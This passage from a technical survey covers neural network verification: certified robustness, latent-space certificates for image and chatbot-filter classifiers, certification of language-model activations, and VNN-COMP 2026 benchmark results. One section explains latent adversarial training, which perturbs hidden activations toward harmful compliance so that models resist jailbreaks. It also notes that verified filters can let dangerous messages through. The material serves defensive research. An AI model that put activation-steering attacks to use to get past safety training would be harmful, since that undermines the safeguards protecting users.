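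Clean, attacked and certified accuracy together divide the test images into four groups: those the network labels wrongly without any attack, those on which an attack succeeds, those the verifier certifies, and those left undecided. Only the undecided group can contain robust images that the verifier failed to certify. The table applies this division to De Palma's attack-trained teachers and their certifiable students, which share the same architecture. The teachers' certified figures come from the first 500 images only.

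| Network | Wrong without attack | Attack succeeds | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, teacher | 11.8% | 15.0% | 72.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, student | 18.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, teacher | 21.8% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, student | 44.9% | 18.3% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, teacher | 59.7% | 15.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
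| Downscaled ImageNet, student | 71.8% | 10.3% | 3.9% | 14.0% |

A better verifier might greatly increase the teachers' certified accuracy, but even a perfect one could add at most 1.3 points for the student at 8/255, because the student's other failures are misclassifications and real counterexamples.

Loose bounds may still have caused some of those errors, because they shaped the student's training. The student's attacked accuracy at 8/255 is 36.8%, compared with 41.6% for the teacher, so requiring provability lowered attacked accuracy by about five points, and it lowered clean accuracy by 23 points.

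A network could also do better on this task than the teacher's 41.6%. On TinyImageNet, De Palma found that a teacher with a different architecture withstood PGD on 40.0% of images instead of 36.1%. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network built for ℓ∞ changes, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is higher than the student's accuracy under attack. At least some of the student's fragility therefore comes from the network and its training rather than from the images.

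### Geometric limits on robustness

Several theorems suggest that high dimension itself makes classifiers fragile. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres, where the task is to say which sphere a point lies on. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a small share μ of the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. The errors are farthest from the other points when they are all gathered in one round cap. In d dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

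Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

With 500 dimensions, the limit on this distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. With 50,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.01. It applies to every classifier except one that makes no errors.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019). They treat an image as a point in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, and assume that no part of the cube is more than V times as likely to contain an image of a given class as it would be under a uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube, the argument shows that the share of its images farther than a Euclidean distance r from a point with a different label is at most

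V × Φ(−√(2π) r).

For uniform data, V = 1, and in any dimension at most 0.6% of the images are farther than 1 from such a point. The typical distance between two random points is √(d/6), which is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet. As the dimension grows, the change needed to fool the classifier therefore becomes tiny compared with the distance between images.

The cube result is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes, the kind in the tables above. If a classifier only checks whether one coordinate exceeds 0.5, its output stays the same under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.25 at half of all points, regardless of the number of dimensions. The theorem therefore cannot explain low certified accuracy at 8/255.

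Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) concerns the size of the network. It considers a network with p parameters that fits n training points with noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs have typical length 1 and are spread out in d dimensions, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

√(nd/p).

A smooth function of many spread-out variables is almost constant, so the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels in d dimensions is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². With L held constant, a smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n when smoothness is not required.

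For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million, and for downscaled ImageNet it is about 16 billion. These figures are only rough thresholds, because the law leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. When LipNeXt grew from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at the largest radius fell. The law does not apply to a network that does not fit noisy labels.

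### Real images do not fill the space

All three results assume that the data are spread through the space, but real images are not spread out in this way. Their neighbouring pixels are usually similar, whereas almost every point in the cube looks like static. If each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image were confined to half its range, V would rise to 2^3,072, or about 10^925. The cube theorem would then guarantee nothing at distances below 26, and such images are typically closer together than that.

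A large V does not show that a robust classifier exists. The same theorem would apply at half the distance to data spread uniformly through that smaller cube, so the data would be just as fragile relative to their spacing. The data avoid these limits only if their structure keeps the classes apart.

Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels but no information, and Shafahi and colleagues conclude that image complexity matters more for robustness than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke likewise suggest replacing the input dimension d with a smaller effective dimension for real data.

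Most pixels in MNIST digits are almost black or almost white, so a network that compares each pixel with 0.5 can ignore most changes of up to 0.3. If pixel values were uniformly distributed, 60% would lie within 0.3 of that threshold. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so this shortcut does not work on CIFAR-10. The theorems do not determine how much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could go at 8/255.

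## Certifying regions of a latent space

Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A verifier can therefore describe each image with a short code, such as the position and angle of the camera, and prove a property for a range of codes instead of a range of pixel values. The codes are points in a latent space. A language model's hidden vectors also form latent spaces, but these have thousands of coordinates per token, so using them does not make the problem smaller.

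### A generator in front of the network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) verified a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. The network takes a picture from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

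Showing that the aircraft stays on the runway requires following it from every starting state over many time steps. The usual method divides the network's input space into cells and bounds the steering angle in each. With 128 pixels, cutting each pixel's range in half already gives 2^128 cells, about 3 × 10^38. It is also unclear which pixel values to allow, since no simple set of limits describes the images that look like a runway.

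Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a generator, a network that produces images, alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Its four inputs are p, θ and two latent variables for whatever else changes in the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can treat like any other.

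They divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier based on zonotopes and input splitting found the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. They then used the aircraft's equations of motion to find which cells it could reach one time step later. By repeating this from cell to cell, they showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, provided that its heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line.

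The generator lowers the input dimension but adds layers through which the verifier must propagate bounds, which loosens them. With only four inputs, splitting the input region can make up for the extra looseness.

### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Because the generator has four inputs, these images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A slight change to a single pixel will usually move an image off this surface, so the proof no longer covers it.

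To see how much the generator misses, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They call the share of training images within a chosen distance the generator's recall. Measuring recall exposed a fault in one of their two generators, which had learned to draw only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line. Recall is less informative about new conditions, because all 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for later work.

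The proof does not cover a real image that differs even very slightly from every generated image. A Lipschitz bound L on the controller could extend the proof to such images, because any image within r of a generated one would then give a steering angle within Lr of the angle for that generated image. Alternatively, the verifier could let every pixel vary around the generated image, but this would raise the effective input dimension from four to 132.

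Two further choices narrow what the proof covers. After the first verification results, Katz, Corso and colleagues found that the generator often produced flawed images near the edge of its latent space. They cut the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removes 36% of the latent square, and report little loss of recall. The generated images are also much simpler than the camera's. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the camera images had 200 × 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values, and a smaller network replaced the original generator to keep verification tractable.

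Ladner and colleagues describe several tasks of this kind from the annual verification competition. One set reuses the taxiing network, and the verifier must determine whether the network's output stays close to a linear approximation. In another, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a discriminator estimates that distance from the picture. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, the distance and four latent variables. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Such a proof shows that the two networks are consistent, but both could be wrong about the distance in the picture.

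A third set concerns handwritten digits that lean to one side. A generator takes a digit and a latent vector that controls how the digit is distorted, and a second network classifies the output. The competition's summary lists 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed digit, so only the eight latent numbers vary. The perturbation set is a ball in this latent space. Its radius is not a direct measure of how far a digit may lean, so a user would have to generate examples to find out.

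### Sentences as boxes of 30 numbers

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, as an image can when a pixel is brightened slightly. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, therefore worked with sentence embeddings, the vectors into which an encoder network turns whole sentences. They wanted to verify two chatbot filters, one that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one that recognises medical queries. In their main experiments, each sentence becomes a vector of 30 numbers, which a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons labels as positive or negative. The verifier analyses only this classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the encoder, which has 22 million.

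Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, and there is no way to turn an arbitrary vector back into text. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the resulting mismatch between regions of vectors and meanings. To measure it, they changed letters, deleted or repeated words, and altered verbs in the positive sentences. For the medical queries, they also rewrote whole sentences with a language model. They then counted how many of the new sentences fell inside the boxes they were trying to verify.

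The table gives the share of boxes that the verifier ERAN proved and the share of new sentences that lie in at least one box. Each box in the third row encloses a sentence and several altered versions of it.

| Boxes | Robot questions: proved | New sentences inside | Medical queries: proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
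| ℓ∞ radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The smallest boxes have excellent proof results, but on the medical queries they contain only ten of 11,209 new sentences, so the certificates cover almost nothing that a user might type.

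Building boxes from altered sentences works better. On the medical queries, boxes built this way have about 200 times the average volume of those with radius 0.05, yet ERAN certified ten times as many of them. These boxes are wide only in directions in which the altered sentences differ. Casadio and colleagues also tried replacing the boxes with zonotopes. On a network trained for robustness, the verifier CORA certified 55.7% of the zonotopes and 29.1% of the boxes.

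Better verifiers and robust training considerably increase the number of proofs. Casadio and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks within boxes of the third kind. The complete verifier Marabou then certified 45.1% of these boxes for the robot questions and 82.2% for the medical queries. α,β-CROWN certified 88.4% of the medical ones.

The columns for new sentences count all boxes, whether or not the verifier proved them. If proved boxes contained sentences at the same rate as the rest, these best results would cover a little over a fifth of the new robot questions and about a quarter of the new medical queries. The true shares may differ, because boxes overlap and larger ones tend to be harder to prove.

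People would probably phrase their questions in more varied ways than the test did. For the robot questions, the boxes were built using six of the eleven kinds of alteration in the test.

### Why a box misses paraphrases

A box is more likely to miss new sentences as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose a box encloses a sentence and six altered versions, spanning the range from the smallest to the largest of the seven values in each coordinate. If an eighth sentence is an independent draw from the same distribution, its value falls outside this range only when it is the smallest or largest of the eight, so it falls inside with probability 6/8. With 30 independent coordinates, the new sentence lies inside the box with probability 0.75^30, or about one in 5,600.

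The measured share is much higher because the coordinates are not independent, small alterations often barely move the vector, and a sentence that misses its own box can fall into another. The calculation still shows how the number of examples needed grows with dimension. Under the same assumptions, a single box would need about 82 examples to contain 48% of new sentences in 30 dimensions, and about 11,000 in 4,096.

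This growth is only proportional to the dimension, so collecting enough examples is feasible. But the resulting box consists almost entirely of vectors that match no sentence, and the verifier has to prove the property for those too. A box's volume is therefore a poor guide to how many sentences it contains. For the robot questions, the boxes built from altered sentences together fill less than 10^−22 of the smallest box around the whole dataset but contain 47.7% of the new sentences. The single box for the whole class has more than 10^19 times the average volume of these boxes and contains only three percentage points more of the new sentences.

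### When a proved box contains the wrong sentences

A box can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the system is one. One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the system is human. If the vectors of both sentences lie in the same proved box, the classifier must mislabel one of them.

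Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that the filter must catch. A filter proved to flag everything in a box may block some harmless messages there, but they accept these false alarms because a filter proved to pass everything in a box may let dangerous messages through.

This choice makes proofs easy to obtain for a poor classifier, since one that labels every sentence positive would pass every such test. Training on the boxes moved the classifiers somewhat toward labeling everything positive. For the robot questions, it raised recall (the share of relevant sentences that the filter flagged) from 91.3% to 98.6%, but precision (the share of flagged sentences that were relevant) fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, precision fell from 96.7% to 60.2%.

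The competition's safeNLP tasks come from the same procedure. In each task, a verifier receives one of two classifiers and a 30-dimensional box, and must determine whether the classifier assigns the positive label to every point in the box. The networks are small, and the proofs cover neither the encoder nor the choice of boxes.

### A linear probe on a hidden vector

The perturbed object can also be a hidden activation, one of the vectors that a large model computes on the way to its output. Researchers often read such vectors with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect some property of the text or of the model's state. For a hidden vector h, the probe computes

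s(h) = w·h + b

and reports the property if s(h) is positive.

Suppose that s is m > 0 at the vector h₀. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, and among all changes of Euclidean length r, the most damaging one points against w and lowers the score by r‖w‖₂. The exact ℓ2 radius within which the verdict stays the same is therefore

m/‖w‖₂.

If every coordinate can change by up to ε, the worst change lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is

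m/‖w‖₁.

Neither formula involves a relaxation or a search, and computing either takes about as much work as running the probe.

For a random unit vector w in 4,096 dimensions and m = 1, the ℓ2 radius is 1. The absolute values of w's coordinates add up to about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51, so the ℓ∞ radius is about 0.02. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √4,096 = 64 would give an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.016.

Certifying several linear probes together is no harder than certifying one. If a safe region is the set of vectors on which 100 linear scores are all positive, its exact radius around h₀ is the smallest of the 100 separate radii. High dimension alone therefore does not make certification hard. However, these certificates cover only the probes' outputs, not how the model behaves when the vector is changed.

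### The layers still to come

To prove something about the model's behaviour, the verifier has to follow the changed vector through all later layers. At the end of a language model, this is almost as easy as with a probe. Llama 3 8B, for example, divides its last hidden vector by the vector's root-mean-square size, multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, and computes one linear score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest. The exact ℓ2 radius for the choice of top token is therefore the smallest of 128,255 radii, one for each comparison between the top token and another token.

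One layer earlier, the problem is already nonlinear. The changed vector passes through an attention layer, which includes products and a softmax, and then through a feed-forward block that multiplies two vectors of 14,336 numbers, both of which depend on the change. Relaxations of these operations lose precision at each layer, and certified radii had already shrunk sharply in text classifiers with only three layers. A change halfway through Llama 3 8B has to pass through 16. A Lipschitz bound for the later layers would avoid carrying relaxations through them, but it might prove little, since the bound for an accurate transformer with 145 million parameters was 10^264.

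Most questions about safety also concern a whole reply, which a model writes one token at a time. If a perturbation can change the top token, the verifier has to follow every alternative, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. With two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible replies. A proof also requires a precise definition of an unwanted reply, which is much harder to write than a list of the wrong classes for a photograph.

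### Many positions at once

A change to one token's vector spreads through attention to every later token. If the perturbation set allows changes at every position of a 512-token text, and each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, the effective input dimension is about 2.1 million, 14 times that of an ImageNet photograph.

A full table of linear coefficients from these activations to the same number of activations one layer later has 4.4 trillion entries and takes about 18 terabytes. In a language model, roughly half the entries are zero because each token depends only on itself and earlier tokens, but this saves far less memory than the small patches of a convolutional network do. The factor √d for converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius is about 1,450 here.

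### No natural radius

Pixel values have a fixed range, so 2/255 is the same change in brightness in every image, but hidden activations have no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its constant term by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Doing this to a whole layer makes the certified radius for changes to that layer's activations ten times as large, although the model is no more robust.

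To interpret a radius, we therefore have to compare it with something, such as the typical length of the vectors. If each of 4,096 coordinates has a typical size of 1, the vector's length is about 64, and the probe's radius of 1 is about 1.6% of that length.

Even a relative radius can be misleading, because coordinates often differ greatly in size. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues recorded in their ordinary transformer was 148,480. If one coordinate of a vector is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are around 1, the vector's length is about 1,002, and 1% of that is about 10. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 10, a small coordinate can change by ten times its normal size, while the large one can change by only 1%.

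A verifier can instead scale each coordinate by how much it varies over a sample of texts. This turns the ball into an ellipsoid and gives the radius a clearer meaning. But the result depends on the sample, and coordinates that rarely change may still have a strong effect on the output.

### Which activations can occur

The deeper difficulty is that nobody has a usable description of the activations that real inputs produce. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^2,615 texts of 512 tokens, and each gives one point in the space of 2.1 million activations. A box in that space has 2^2,097,152 corners, a number with 631,306 digits, so almost all corners would remain unused even if every text led to a different one.

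The embedding gap therefore also occurs here, on a larger scale. A small ball around one text's activations may contain no other text's activations, so a certificate for it covers no additional texts. A larger ball may contain the activations of some paraphrases, but also many activations that no prompt can produce. If the verifier finds a counterexample among those, the proof fails even though no user could trigger the failure. A paraphrase can also produce activations far from the original's, because a different word order changes the vectors at many positions.

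One could train a generator to produce plausible activations from a short code, as Katz, Corso and colleagues did for runway images. The proof would then have the same limits as theirs, and checking the generator's coverage would be harder than with images, because people can't tell by looking whether a vector of 4,096 numbers is realistic.

### Why samples cannot fill the space

If no formula describes the region, it can in principle still be certified by testing a dense grid of points in it. A Lipschitz bound can extend the result at each tested point to a small ball around it, and the proof is complete once these balls cover the region. In the runway example, which has two state variables, 16,384 cells were enough.

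In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so covering a ball of radius R with balls of radius r takes at least (R/r)^d of them. For a single hidden vector with d = 4,096, covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233, of them. Even if the large ball's radius is only 1% greater than that of the small balls, the cover needs at least 5 × 10^17 small balls.

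Random sampling does not avoid this problem, because random changes almost never point in the damaging direction, as with the linear image classifier in the discussion of sampling. For the probe with m = 1, testing a million random changes of length 10, ten times the certified radius, would almost certainly reveal no failure.

### Attacking activations instead of certifying them

Gradient-based search finds damaging directions that random tests miss, and latent adversarial training uses these directions to make a model more robust. Stephen Casper and colleagues described the method in 2024, and later that year Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues applied a targeted version to chat models including Llama 3 8B.

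In each training step, the program runs the model on a prompt and computes how small changes to its hidden activations would affect the loss. Over several updates, it moves the activations towards unwanted behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, while keeping the total change within an ℓ2 ball. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. This method applies the PGD attack from image classification to hidden activations. It needs only ordinary forward and backward passes and computes no bounds, so it works on models with billions of parameters.

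Attacks on activations are also easier to compute than attacks on text. Activations can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, whereas changing a prompt means replacing whole tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that training a model against attacks on its activations made it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) than a strong text-based method did, with far less computation.

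The method does not prove that any ball of activations is safe. As with images, a failed attack does not rule out a successful one, and De Palma's results on attack-trained classifiers show that a verifier may be able to certify only a few of the inputs that withstand attacks. No verifier can yet measure this gap for the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model. Successful attacks are also hard to interpret, because the changed activations may not correspond to any prompt.

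### Recent certificates for language models

*CluCERT* (2025) uses a form of randomized smoothing to certify language models against word replacements. If the certified radius is 3, the prediction stays the same whichever three words an attacker replaces. Every point in this perturbation set is a text, so the embedding gap does not arise. But replacing three words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the guarantee means that the model's prediction stays the same even then.

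*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) seeks formal certificates of fairness and of robustness to changes such as synonym substitutions. It notes that checking every combination of synonyms one by one is infeasible. If 20 words in a sentence each have four synonyms, the sentence has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. It finds that such changes shift the average output of a model's internal modules in a consistent direction, and it corrects for this shift without retraining. The correction increases the share of examples with a certified distance to the decision boundary. These certificates assume random changes, so they do not cover changes an attacker chooses.

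No widely known work from 2025 or 2026 gives a worst-case certificate for a ball of hidden activations in a language model with billions of parameters. The closest results are much smaller in scale. For example, Liu and colleagues study TinyBERT, a four-layer model, and let the vector of a single word vary over 312 coordinates.

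## Benchmarks for verifying large networks

Researchers who publish a new verifier usually choose their own networks, time limits and hardware, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run competing tools on the same tasks every year since 2020. Its results are the most direct evidence of how large a network current verifiers can handle, but a tool's score also depends heavily on how the tasks were chosen.

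### Rules and scoring

A benchmark is a set of related tasks, or instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Research groups and companies propose the benchmarks, and the teams that enter tools vote on them. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track.

The time limits for the tasks in a benchmark are supposed to total at most six hours. This works more like a guideline, since two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. Proposers can divide the time among tasks as they like. The 18 VGG-16 tasks have an average of 20 minutes each, compared with about two minutes per task for ACAS Xu. Very long proofs, such as the 22-hour one for the drone controller, cannot appear in the results.

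Each team picks one of three types of rented computer that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two have fewer processors and a GPU, one with 16 GB of memory and the other with 24 GB. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools, including the top eight, ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown" gets nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if fewer than one guess in 16 is wrong. Nobody knows the right answer to most tasks in advance, so when two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

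The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, count negative totals as zero, and add up the results. All benchmarks therefore have equal weight, so a VGG-16 task counts 60 times as much as one of the 1,080 safeNLP tasks. The best tool can score 100 without settling every task, as α,β-CROWN did on the certified-training benchmark, where it settled 63%.

On safeNLP, NeuralSAT settled 963 tasks correctly, but penalties for 86 wrong answers took its total to −3,270 points, which counted as zero. Without those penalties, it would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place overall. But because totals cannot go below zero, a tool can lose at most 100 of a possible 2,400 points on one benchmark, even with hundreds of errors.

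### The 2026 ranking

The 2026 edition had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025. The table shows the regular track, which had 3,373 tasks. Penalties include wrong answers and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
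|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
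| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

The runner-up, vibecheck, is a new tool written largely by Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers say may be new. It beat every established tool except α,β-CROWN. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

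Vibecheck also received no penalties in the regular track, which means that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs. This is encouraging for code that an AI system wrote, but it doesn't show that all the proofs are correct.

### Results on the larger networks

The next table lists the size of the networks, the number of inputs that vary, and α,β-CROWN's results. It includes ACAS Xu for comparison. The last column combines timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers, which Ladner and colleagues do not count separately.

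| Tasks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Object detection (Yolo) | unclear | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
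| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The overview of the benchmarks in the competition report conflicts with other parts of the report, so some of these figures need care. The overview places seven regular benchmarks, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers, in the extended track. It lists Yolo with up to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, almost the same as its entry for a set of networks used in computer systems, but the task description gives Yolo's input as a 52 × 52 pixel image in three colours, or 8,112 values. For TinyImageNet, the overview gives 9,408 inputs and the description gives 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288. The networks may take cropped photographs, since 9,408 is 56 × 56 × 3.

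α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 task, including at least one in which the whole photograph varies. Fifteen of the proofs took 9 to 26 seconds, and the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds. Vibecheck also proved one of those three tasks, and no other tool proved any of them. The slow tasks may be the ones with the most varying pixels, but the report does not list the number of varying pixels or the radius for each task.

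The six Collins Aerospace tasks have the most varying inputs in the competition, and four tools refuted all six, so none of these tasks has led to a proof. A large input dimension makes it harder to prove that no counterexample exists than to find one, because a single backward pass through the network shows an attacker which way to change every input.

### How the tasks were chosen

Many proposers remove easy tasks. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that a basic form of CROWN could already certify. The share of tasks proved is therefore lower than it would be on randomly chosen images from the same datasets.

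The certified-training benchmark shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a verifier's success rate. It uses the six image classifiers described at the start, on which α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Konstantin Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks to include 18 on which the verifier had timed out and 18 that had taken it more than 100 seconds. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 open, a success rate of 63%.

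How the networks were trained also affects the results. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's own bounds, one of the two transformers was trained partly on interval bounds, and all six classifiers in the certified-training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP. Another benchmark, from the CORA team, covers nine networks with the same architecture, trained on three datasets in three ways, including ordinary training. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved only 25 of 180 tasks and refuted 127.

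Most radii are small, such as 1/255 for the transformers. The traffic-sign tasks use radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels, and no tool proved robustness in any of them. Their networks restrict most weights and activations to −1 or 1, so a neuron's output can jump between the two values, and linear bounds enclose such a jump poorly. The 45 tasks come in groups of five. Within each group, the time to find a counterexample generally falls from one task to the next, which suggests that the radius increases. If so, eight of the nine unsolved tasks have the smallest radius.

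The property being verified can also be weak. The Yolo network divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five bounding boxes for each, or 845 in total. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence, so a proof does not rule out that other boxes report objects that are not there.

Counterexamples also count as solved tasks. They make up 37% of the tasks that α,β-CROWN solved in the regular track. In the extended track, it solved all 245 tasks, 154 of them with counterexamples. On three of the six extended benchmarks, no tool proved any property.

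Teams also know many of the tasks well, because several benchmarks return year after year. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Yolo, although vibecheck, a separate program, did almost as well on most of them. Each team also supplies its tool's settings, though NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The organisers suggest less tuning as one idea for future editions. The results show what experts can achieve on familiar kinds of network, and a newcomer with a new network may do worse.

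### What a simple verifier can solve

Kaulen entered SuperSimple to measure how much of the competition requires advanced methods. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops without an answer if none of these settles the task. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

In the regular track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The gap in proofs varied greatly between benchmarks, as these counts show.

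| Tasks | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| CORA team's classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Slanted digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| Networks in computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| Yolo | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |
| Certified training | 0 | 27 |

On the malware tasks, which have about 4,000 inputs, plain bound propagation was almost as good as the winning tool. Kaulen suggests that such a benchmark is largely solved and can no longer distinguish between modern verifiers.

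The selection of tasks and the lack of a GPU both help explain the zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN proved several TinyImageNet tasks in less than four seconds, probably with little or no splitting. On the Yolo tasks that both tools proved, SuperSimple took around two minutes and α,β-CROWN about two seconds. SuperSimple may therefore have run out of time on some photographs for which its bounds would have been tight enough.

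### Tasks with known answers

The organisers can check a counterexample directly, but they accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Tasks whose answers are known in advance can test the verifiers themselves.

Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from random logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be satisfied, as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools settled all 100 tasks correctly. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark. A valid counterexample must set every input to 0 or 1, so some of its answers may have been counterexamples that were almost valid. The networks have at most 100 inputs and a single hidden layer, so the benchmark tests whether the code is correct, not whether it scales.

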